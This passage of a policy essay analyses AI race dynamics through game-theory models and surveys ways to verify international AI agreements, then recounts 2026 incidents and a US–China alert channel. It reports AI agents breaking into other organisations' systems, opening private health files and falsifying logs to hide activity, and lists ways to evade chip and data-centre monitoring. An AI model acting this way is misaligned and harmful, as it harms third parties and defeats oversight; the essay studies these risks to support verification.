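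This matters most inside the company. As Anthropic described it, the order barred foreign employees from the models but did not forbid American employees from using them or giving them access to the company's own systems. Even a broader order would have been hard to enforce inside the company. Customers notice when a public model disappears, but they can't see whether engineers are still running it on a private cluster. Officials would need evaluators on the premises, or employees willing to report what they saw.

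Washington also could not have sent the same letter to a developer in China. Hot Air objects that Amodei's law would bind only American companies, while Chinese ones have published the parameters of new flagship models nearly every month this year. Amodei answers that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and that tighter export controls on chips would help preserve it. His answer works only while the lead lasts. China could restrain its own developers by law, probably more abruptly than the United States could, but only if its government wanted to.

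## Whether breaking ranks pays

A government that could restrain its own companies may still choose not to. It may expect to gain by going ahead while its rivals hold back, or it may only fear that they won't hold back. The fear is easier to deal with, because inspections can relieve it. If a government wants to go ahead even when it is sure its rivals are holding back, others will have to punish it or pay it to stop.

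### A worked example

Suppose two rivals each choose between holding back and racing, where racing might mean connecting a powerful AI to the real world before anyone knows whether it is safe. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that holds back while the other races gets 0.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

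If racing alone is worth 4, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise to hold back is worth little, since each side would want to break it even if it were certain the other would keep it.

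Now suppose the winner also suffers from any catastrophe it causes, so that racing alone is worth only 2. Each side then does better by holding back if its rival holds back, but still does better by racing if its rival races. This is a *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt. If *q* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better whenever *q* is above 50%.

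The value drops from 4 to 2 only if the harm reaches the side that caused it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the damage fell first on Hugging Face. A company that expects accidents like this, which mostly harm others, is still playing something close to the first game. The second game applies to disasters so large that whoever causes them can't escape the harm.

A penalty, like a shared catastrophe, can make restraint the better choice. If the others detect a lone defector with probability *d* and impose a penalty *L*, the value of racing alone falls from the earlier value of 4 to 4 − *dL* on average. Restraint against a restrained rival is then better when *dL* exceeds 1. The penalty must be above 2 if the others detect half of all violations, and above 10 if they detect only a tenth.

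Each side still needs some confidence that the other will hold back. If nobody punishes a side for racing when its rival is racing too, holding back is the better choice only when *q* is above 1/*dL*. This threshold is 50% when *dL* is 2 and 20% when *dL* is 5. The penalty must also arrive before the violation has made the violator too strong to punish.

The European Union's maximum fine for large companies is 3% of worldwide annual turnover. If the chance of detection were 50%, the expected fine would be at most 1.5% of a year's turnover. A company that expected to earn more than that from a forbidden connection would still profit, unless the European Commission also made it withdraw the model.

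### How bad the catastrophe has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calculates when the first game turns into the second. Each side gets 0 if nobody builds a superintelligence. The winner of a race gets *W* if its system stays under control, but if the winner loses control, which happens with probability *p*, everyone loses *D*. A side that races alone can expect (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is negative when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*).

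If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, breaking ranks is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Hunter Ash, who thinks the race can't be stopped, said the chance of disaster would need to be "well north of 50%". That is right only for someone who thinks winning is at least as good as disaster is bad. A commenter on the essay points out that some leaders may think this, because people who expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death have a lot to gain by hurrying.

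The crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, which was what worried Ash. But the worse losing is, the more each side must trust the other to hold back, an effect the essay doesn't calculate. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, and each side is equally likely to win if both race. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, holding back is the better choice when the rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If losing is as bad as the disaster, the rival must be more than 80% likely to hold back. So a state that sees defeat as the end of the country can still have good reason to hold back, but it needs much stronger evidence that its rival is doing so.

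### How much speed carelessness buys

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can substitute for people on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. The first country to build it receives *A* and the second receives *B*. Each country chooses a careful path or a fast one that neglects safety, and if either chooses the fast path, both lose *c*. A careful country racing a fast one still has a chance *x* of finishing first, where *x* is less than half.

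A country that speeds up while its rival stays careful raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in a trust dilemma.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%. Speeding up is then worth 0.25 × 80 = 20. If the fast path brings a 10% chance of catastrophe, each country's loss from the catastrophe must exceed 200 before restraint makes sense. If cutting corners helps so little that *x* is 45%, speeding up is worth only 4, and the loss only has to exceed 40. Someone who wants restraint can therefore make progress by showing that careful developers lose little time, even if nobody changes their mind about the danger.

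Abraham and colleagues also let the countries invest over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Until it arrives, both earn ordinary returns from AI. Suppose each country sticks to one path, and a country that speeds up alone gets 10 more when AGI arrives than it would from restraint. If the chance of arrival is 5% a round, a country will choose restraint only if restraint earns it at least about 0.5 more per round than speeding up. If the chance is 50%, it needs 10 more per round. Restraint therefore becomes harder to keep up as AGI gets closer, when it matters most.

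In ordinary business, the country that moves faster may well earn more each round. Both countries can still show restraint if each would respond to any violation by racing permanently. That threat works when they earn more if both are careful than if both race, and when AGI is still far enough away.

Abraham and colleagues model a country's choice between building AGI hastily and building it carefully. Because the country builds AGI either way, their result doesn't show whether anyone should build or connect such a system at all.

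### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence believe that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue, without defending these beliefs, that anyone who holds them should be afraid of racing.

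The first danger is war, because China or Russia might attack an American project before it was finished. MAIM rests on the same reasoning. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals hadn't noticed what superintelligence would do, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, which would be very hard with data centres of that size. Or its rivals might hold off because they thought they were about to win, but then the American lead would be too small to leave time for safety work.

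The second danger is loss of control. A system can give a decisive advantage only if it improves too quickly for anyone else to catch up, and such rapid improvement leaves its developers the least time to learn how to control it. The third danger is that the few people in charge of an American superintelligence could dominate the rest of the country, so winning the race might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

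Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0. With these values, restraint is the better choice whenever the rival is more than about 11% likely to hold back, so even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough. This threshold depends heavily on the value assigned to mutual restraint. If that value were 3 instead of 10, the rival would have to be more than 50% likely to hold back.

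In another, less encouraging example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. Restraint would be the better choice only if it were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build. Katzke and Futerman argue that building is worse than the 10% suggests because it also risks war and the loss of democracy. Their argument is reasonable for war, but the loss of democracy is a weaker deterrent because the leader making the decision might be the one who gains power.

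Someone who expects AI to bring only gradual advantages can reject the whole argument, but that person also has much less reason to race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that racing is rational however terrible the catastrophe would be, if it would hurt every player equally. The harm then enters every player's calculation in the same way and cancels out, so only the prize affects the decision.

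In the worked example, breaking ranks pays when the rival is certain to race, because a side then suffers the catastrophe whether or not it races too, and may as well try to win. It doesn't pay when the rival might hold back, because a side's own restraint can then prevent the catastrophe. A government's view of these two papers should therefore depend heavily on whether it thinks its own decision affects whether anyone builds a dangerous system.

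### More competitors

One country's restraint makes less difference when there are many competitors. Suppose a single defector leaves everyone who held back with a payoff of 0. In the trust dilemma above, an actor with one rival then needs to be 50% sure that the rival will hold back before it does the same. If rivals decide independently, an actor with five of them must be 87% sure of each, and an actor with twenty must be 97% sure of each. The unilateralist's curse makes it likely that somebody defects, and so it also gives careful actors a reason not to wait.

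*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of teams competing to build the first AI affects the care each one takes. In the model, each team has a skill level and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. All teams have the same enmity, which is how much they mind losing to a rival. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

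They calculate how many precautions teams would take once none could do better by changing only its own choice. The table applies their formulas to a case with an enmity of 1, where teams' skills can differ by up to twice the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
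| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

The model assumes that disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions, so these percentages aren't forecasts. But it does show how competition can lead teams to take fewer precautions even when they all want to avoid a disaster. Lower enmity reduces the risk, which falls from 42% to 23% for two fully informed teams when enmity is 0.5. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they can slightly reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

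More surprisingly, a leader that knows its nearest rival is close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Inspections don't necessarily have this effect, because the harmful knowledge is about how capable a rival is, not whether it is keeping an agreement. Inspectors would ideally report compliance without revealing capability, though that may be hard in practice.

### Buying a rival's restraint

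A leader might also give a laggard something for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines a deal in which the leader shares its older discoveries and the laggard stops its own research. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit and may be the one that produces a transformative AI. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both sides. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

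The leader can't easily use money to persuade the laggard to stop racing. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, and the laggard can foresee this. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing.

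Whether the two sides make a deal depends partly on how far the laggard is behind the leader. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind either accepts a deal or gives up anyway. When they are worth more, a deal may require a gap that is neither too large nor too small. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it might win. At two discoveries, both sides prefer the deal. At three or more, the leader isn't worried enough to share anything. Raising the stakes of the final breakthrough can make a deal easier, because the leader has more to lose to a laggard that still has a chance.

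Stafford and Trager measure the gap in discoveries rather than in months, so nobody can say whether a lead of about seven months falls in the middle range. Distillation also weakens America's position in such a deal, because Chinese companies that can learn from American models without permission have less reason to promise anything in return.

Even a successful deal would remove only one of the two competitors. The leader would still build the transformative AI and could choose what to connect it to.

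### What people do when they play

All these models assume that the players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do in an online game with 338 participants. Each participant ran a company that competed against one other company. In every round, safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and paid more straight away. *To regulate or not*, an evolutionary model from 2019, similarly assumed that safe developers pay more and move more slowly.

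A race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the two companies split if they tied. But a company that won or tied could lose everything it had earned, and the risk rose the more often it had chosen unsafe development. For a company that always chose it, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

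Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both were wrong. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Many people chose unsafe development even in the 90% version.

The more interesting results came from a later search through the data, so they need confirmation. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. When the two companies were level and the participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead.

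This looks more like fear than greed, which would be good news for people who want an agreement. However, the game is a poor test of the trust dilemma, because a setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk, so no player could ruin the other or prevent a shared disaster by holding back. Strangers playing a short game for small sums may also behave differently from a company's board. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put language models into the same race, and into versions with more than two companies, and found that the models played more extreme strategies than people had, so researchers can't simply substitute AI players for human ones.

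Role-playing games are less controlled but much richer. In *Intelligence Rising*, players explore possible futures for AI and decide how the actors in them respond. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years. It reports that races were destabilising, international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their countries. Katzke and Futerman add that the runners-up in these games regularly went to war. A state that was behind could see a rival's deployment as a threat to its existence, because no treaty protected its independence afterwards.

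Games like this are good for finding moves that a simple model leaves out, such as a loser starting a war, which none of the four values in the worked example allows for. They are much worse at showing how often something would happen. The designers decide how quickly AI improves and how dangerous it is, and players risk nothing by starting a war. Facilitators may also remember the dramatic games best. The 43 games are good evidence that intelligent people can talk themselves into a dangerous race, but not that governments usually would.

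### When the actors disagree about the danger

In most of these models, all players have the same opinion of the danger, but real actors disagree about it. Suppose one actor thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely and values racing alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3. Its rival takes the danger seriously and values racing alone at only 2. The optimist races whatever its rival does. The worried actor knows this, so it races too, because it gets 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Both end up with 1, although the worried actor would gladly have held back if the optimist had, and even the optimist would have preferred mutual restraint.

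The same thing can happen when nobody is an optimist, if each actor suspects that the other is one. A public statement of concern does little to remove the suspicion, because an actor that planned to race would also want its rivals to think it was worried.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that most of the people in charge take the danger seriously enough for restraint to make sense. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Sam Altman has said it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said something similar. In a speech, Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 10% is exactly the crossover point between racing and restraint for someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and "not zero" could be on either side of that point.

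Actors can also disagree about how much they would gain by winning. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a country disarm a nuclear rival. A first strike would be enormously complicated, nobody could test it realistically, and the defender could use decoys or keep its systems off networks. If he is right, the winner would gain much less than supporters of a race expect, and a country would give up less by holding back. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence may still race or attack.

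Better evidence about the danger might worry an optimist. If it doesn't, a penalty can still work, because even an actor who thinks AI is perfectly safe can expect to lose a market or a supply of chips for breaking ranks. An agreement therefore needs real penalties if the actors disagree about the danger, but might need only inspections if they all fear the same disaster.

### What would settle the point

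Some of the quantities in these models are measurable. Developers could publish how much time their precautions take, which would give a rough estimate of how much faster they could go without them. Anthropic's six-week delay is one such figure. The prize for being first is harder to measure. Chinese companies tend to catch up within months, which suggests that being first with an ordinary model brings only a temporary advantage, but this is little evidence about a system that could stop its rivals from catching up at all.

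The terms a government asks for also show which situation it is in. If it would hold back as soon as it could check on its rival, it is in a trust dilemma. If it also needs the threat of punishment to keep its own promise, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it turns down even a universal pause that everyone could enforce, it would rather both sides raced than both held back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calls this *deadlock*, and notes that the side favoured to win can be in it even when the other side would prefer to stop.

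A country with a 75% chance of winning would prefer an open race to mutual restraint as long as the chance of disaster is below about 5%, assuming that losing is as bad as winning is good and disaster is nine times worse. It would then have little reason to agree to inspections or penalties. Trump's statement that the United States won't be putting on brakes and his wish to keep its lead are easier to explain by this preference than by a fear that China would cheat.

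## Whether a violation would be seen in time

Inspections relieve a government's fear of being cheated only if they catch the cheat while somebody can still stop it. *Breakout time* is the time between the start of a violation and the point at which nobody can undo its harm or advantage. Inspectors and governments are fast enough if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warnings that are both reliable and early. A reliable method is very likely to catch a violation, and an early one catches it before the cheating country has gained any meaningful advantage. An annual audit that never missed a hidden data centre would be reliable, but it could still give a cheating country almost a year's head start.

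### Months for training, perhaps minutes for connecting

Suppose a country secretly starts a training run that will take 120 days. If inspectors notice it after 60 days and other governments need 30 more to stop it, they have 30 days to spare. If better training methods cut the run to 80 days, those governments are 10 days too late, even though the inspectors notice it just as quickly.

Frontier training still leaves inspectors a lot to find because it uses a huge number of chips for months, but connecting a finished model may take only a few minutes and a few chips.

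The breakout time for a connection depends on what the system does next, and it can be longer than those few minutes. If a company gives an agent control of its purchasing, its rivals may have months before the advantage becomes hard to reverse. But once an agent has shown its owner a confidential file, nobody can undo the disclosure, and a system that copied itself to computers outside its developer's control might become impossible to recall within hours.

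Response times vary too. A government can stop a cooperative company on its own territory within hours, as the American government did with Anthropic in June. Under the MIRI draft, the response to another state would start with diplomacy and sanctions, which could take months, so even instant detection might not be enough to stop a dangerous connection abroad.

### What inspectors would need to know

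*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how rival states could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. For the uses a country declares, inspectors have to confirm that its models came from the reported process and have the required properties, such as a passing score on a weapons test. To rule out undeclared uses, they also have to account for the computing time of every known data centre and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

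Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

1. Security features built into the chips record what they do.
2. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips.
3. Sensors measure things like a data centre's power use.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies look for violations on their own.

They think any one layer could verify compliance if states implemented it fully, and using several would protect against the failure of one. If each layer caught half of all violations, independently of the others, all six together would miss one violation in 64. The three that rely on people, which states could use soonest, would together miss one in eight.

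The real figure for those three is probably worse, because a small, loyal team could weaken all of them at once. Its members are unlikely to become whistleblowers, and they may also lie well in interviews and be hard for spies to recruit.

The table lists the main methods, including some that Baker and colleagues treat as supplements.

| Method | What it sees | How a cheat might evade it | Readiness |
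|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and inspections | How many chips a site has, and whether any leave | Divert chips before inspectors count them | Inspections could start at once, given access |
| On-chip records | Where a chip is or what it runs | Tamper with the chip or steal its secret key | Basic features exist, but secure versions need years of work |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Disguise forbidden work as declared work | Needs development; one version might take under two years |
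| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Hide the site's consumption, for example inside a power plant | Works for large sites, but only coarsely |
| Satellites | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Build underground or release the heat into water | States already use them for other treaties |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Keep the project small and secret | Nearly ready, with unclear effectiveness |

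### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. A developer may be able to spread one training run over many sites, some with perhaps 5,000 chips, and a site that small is easy to overlook.

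Under the MIRI draft, countries would update their chip registers at least every 90 days. Without cameras, chips that disappeared the day after a count might not be missed for nearly three months. That could be soon enough to interrupt a six-month training run, but it would be too late to stop someone from connecting a powerful AI to the real world. A dangerous connection also may not require moving any chips.

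New chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. The time each reply took would show roughly where the chip was. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place, so Scher and Thiergart think this method needs more secure chips than those now in use.

### Checking what the chips do

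A data centre could keep a list of its jobs and prove that they leave too little chip time for a violation. Inspectors would rerun some of the jobs to check the list. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and inspectors can account for 95% of their time in a 30-day month. The missing 5% equals 500 chips running all month. That is far too little to train a successor to Astra in any reasonable time, but it could be plenty to run a dangerous agent.

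The reruns would have to happen on computers that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's secrets, and Baker and colleagues list building such computers among the unsolved problems. Cheaters might also design code and data to fool a partial rerun.

Network taps would provide another check on the list by comparing the data that passes between chips with what the declared jobs should produce. Scher and Thiergart also like a simpler method that restricts the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The slow connection could carry text answers, but not the much larger updates that chips must exchange to train a model together. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But the method is designed to let finished models keep working, so it wouldn't stop anyone from connecting one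 to the real world.

Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring every copy of a deployed model is critical to many policy goals, but difficult because inspectors have to know about every copy. They suggest security strong enough to keep a model's parameters from leaving a data centre, which inspectors could then watch closely. This could work for a model that one company keeps to itself, but not for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

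They also suggest building AI systems that refuse to help anyone violate an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable systems, which are the ones that worry people most.

### Power, heat and people

Inspectors or spies could estimate a data centre's computing from its electricity consumption. Infrared satellite images could reveal the heat from a large site even if its owner had disguised the building. Both methods suit the search for a huge secret training project, but neither shows well what a known data centre is doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish permitted work from forbidden training that a state was trying to disguise. Connecting a new agent might hardly change a data centre's electricity consumption.

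Staff can see much more. An engineer who knows that the company plans to give a model its own credentials might report the plan before anyone carries it out, which no satellite could do. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's logs would have a similar advantage. But governments can stop employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. If only two people know about a connection and both support it, interviews may reveal nothing.

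Baker and colleagues limited their study to large-scale computing, partly so that inspectors could leave smaller users alone. The limit is sensible because inspections can expose trade secrets and concentrate power. But it also means that even all six of their layers together wouldn't be designed to catch someone who connects one model, running on a few chips, to the real world.

### Chips that enforce the rules

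A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, is a secure processor attached to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that can disable the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor can report what the chip is doing or stop it from doing something forbidden. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips.

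Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how rival states could come to trust these devices. They would watch each other's factories, send processors to testing sites at random, and thoroughly examine a small sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If somebody had compromised *n* devices during manufacture, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is

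1 − 0.999^*n*.

The chance that sampling catches at least one compromised device is about 63% if 1,000 devices are compromised, under 10% if 100 are, and 0.1% if only one is. Training a forbidden model would require compromising many devices, but removing a finished model from the monitored system might require compromising only one. Sampling therefore protects much better against secret training than against a stolen model, though other safeguards would improve the odds of detection.

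Chips that only report a violation leave governments to decide how to respond. Chips that enforce the rules could detect and block a violation almost immediately. They could also make an agreement more stable, because a country couldn't abandon it overnight. It would first have to defeat the protection on its chips or obtain other chips, and its rivals might notice. Each side would then have less reason to break the agreement first out of fear that the other was about to. Aarne and Petrie conclude that comprehensive agreements based on such chips could be stable under reasonable assumptions.

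The same chips could also make an agreement less stable. Whoever controls the rules might be able to cripple a rival's economy, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate flaw could let one group of countries restrict another's chips in unexpected ways. A government that feared this would want a reserve of chips without the devices, but it could use that reserve to cheat. If everyone used the same design, a country that found a flaw in it could defeat the enforcement everywhere.

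Baker and colleagues would solve the trust problem by passing everything through two processors, one made by each side, and locking the device if they disagree. This might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which seems small for a treaty between superpowers. They would also require several parties to approve any enforcement action. That protects against abuse, but if the parties have to discuss each case, enforcement loses some of the speed that made it attractive.

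Chips that enforce an agreement would probably make it more stable once it existed, but they would make governments more reluctant to join. Like the approved-model chips in the hardwired pause, they would do little to control what an approved model did with a password, since a chip can't easily distinguish an authorised bank transfer from an unauthorised one.

### The incidents of 2026

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August, 44 to 74 days later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event and 10 to 40 days after finding out. So even if OpenAI had detected the access immediately, it might not have warned the government promptly.

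The attack on Hugging Face came to light faster. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that they were probably responsible. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days earlier, on 16 July.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. If the earliest break-in was that month, the public heard about it 91 to 120 days later. Google and Meta have also reported that their agents hacked other companies during safety tests, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026), which gives no dates for these cases.

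| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | First known warning to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australian health files | 18 June | August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |
| Anthropic models in three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |

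An agent needs very little time to read a private file, so a warning that arrives weeks later can't prevent the harm. These delays are strong evidence that the monitoring in place was much too slow to stop a dangerous connection. They are weaker evidence about what good monitoring could achieve, because no outside inspector was responsible for catching these agents. But a real defector would plan to hide its violation from a rival state, and these companies had no such plan. Nobody knows the delay for incidents still undiscovered.

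The Hugging Face case also shows that a system can tamper with the evidence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing a Reuters report, says that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Inspectors shouldn't rely on records that the monitored system can edit. This is a good reason to use taps and on-chip records, provided the agents can't access those too.

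### Nobody has to decide to connect it

An AI system can reach the real world without anyone deciding to connect it, but most plans for stopping a dangerous connection assume that somebody makes that decision. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the systems reached other people's computers while their developers were running tests, and nobody at OpenAI had issued a password for Hugging Face.

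If no one planned the violation, a whistleblower would have no plan to report, and a spy reading the executives' emails would learn only that they expected the test to stay inside the company.

An agreement that forbids only deliberate connections would therefore miss some dangerous ones. Developers would also need rules for isolating systems during tests, and outside evaluators would need to look for ways out before an AI finds them. The owners of hospitals, banks and websites need good defences too, because they may see the intrusion first. A country that finds a rival's AI in its power grid also won't know whether the attack was deliberate or accidental.

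### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have tried for several years to set up a way to warn each other about AI emergencies. After the first high-level discussions in California, a large American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to talk about runaway AI. The Chinese delegation treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until this spring, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments.

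On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to a Chinese delegation led by Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving them out probably helped, given what had happened in Switzerland.

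Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to create the channel, according to the White House (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to continue a wider AI dialogue, with another meeting by November. But they signed no formal AI agreement at the summit (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

The channel still needed rules. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts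 down a hospital.

Chinese officials seem to have wanted detailed rules as well. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what the November talks might cover, based on conversations with people involved on the Chinese side. The topics included which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one. The last would be the hardest to enforce, because a government can always claim it didn't know about the incident.

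Sometimes a government really won't know. Suppose the files that OpenAI's agent opened on 18 June had belonged to the Chinese government. If OpenAI had told Washington on 10 September and Washington had called Beijing within a minute, the warning would still have been 84 days late, because the channel can speed up only the call between the two governments.

The channel could still prevent a war. If a Chinese power company found an American AI in its network, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the intrusion was an accident. Beijing would need some reason to believe the caller, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Sharing logs would help, but Triolo says the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

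### What happened in November

Before he left for China, Bessent said the two countries would use the next dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed never to launch a major military operation without a person involved.

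That understanding concerns one of the most dangerous effectors, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it isn't in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two governments haven't explained how they would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, because a satellite photograph of a missile launch can't show whether an officer considered the order for an hour or approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

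The next day, Trump said that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

The dialogue was a separate meeting. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set it for 27 November. Three days before that date, an opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as planned. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or, if it did, whether it settled anything. The leaders' public announcements left open which incidents to report and how quickly.

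### What would settle the point

Governments could measure detection times before relying on them. A government could hide 1,000 chips on its own territory and see how long foreign inspectors took to find them. It should repeat the exercise with 100 chips and with chips spread over many sites, because one success with a large data centre would prove little. Baker and colleagues also want pilot programmes and tests in which experts try to defeat the verification methods.

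An AI company could run a similar exercise for connections. A few employees would secretly give a harmless agent an unauthorised login, and the embedded evaluators would try to detect it. The longest detection time would be more informative than the average, since a defector would choose the method that took longest to detect. Companies could also publish when each real incident happened, when they discovered it and when they told somebody outside the company.

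The breakout time is harder to measure. Developers could report how quickly training is becoming cheaper, which would show how fast the time available to stop a secret run is shrinking. For connections, testers could measure how far an agent gets in a realistic simulated network in an hour, a day and a week. If evaluators need two days to notice an unauthorised login and the agent can copy itself out of the network in one day, detection comes too late and the developer has to prevent the connection.

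## How many actors could do it, and what export controls change

Inspection is much easier when only a few actors could break the rules. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly taking a dangerous step, the chance that at least one takes it is about 14% with three developers and nearly 100% with three thousand.

Far fewer actors can build a frontier model than can run one. American export controls on AI chips mostly affect who can build one.

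### Who can build a frontier model, and who can run one

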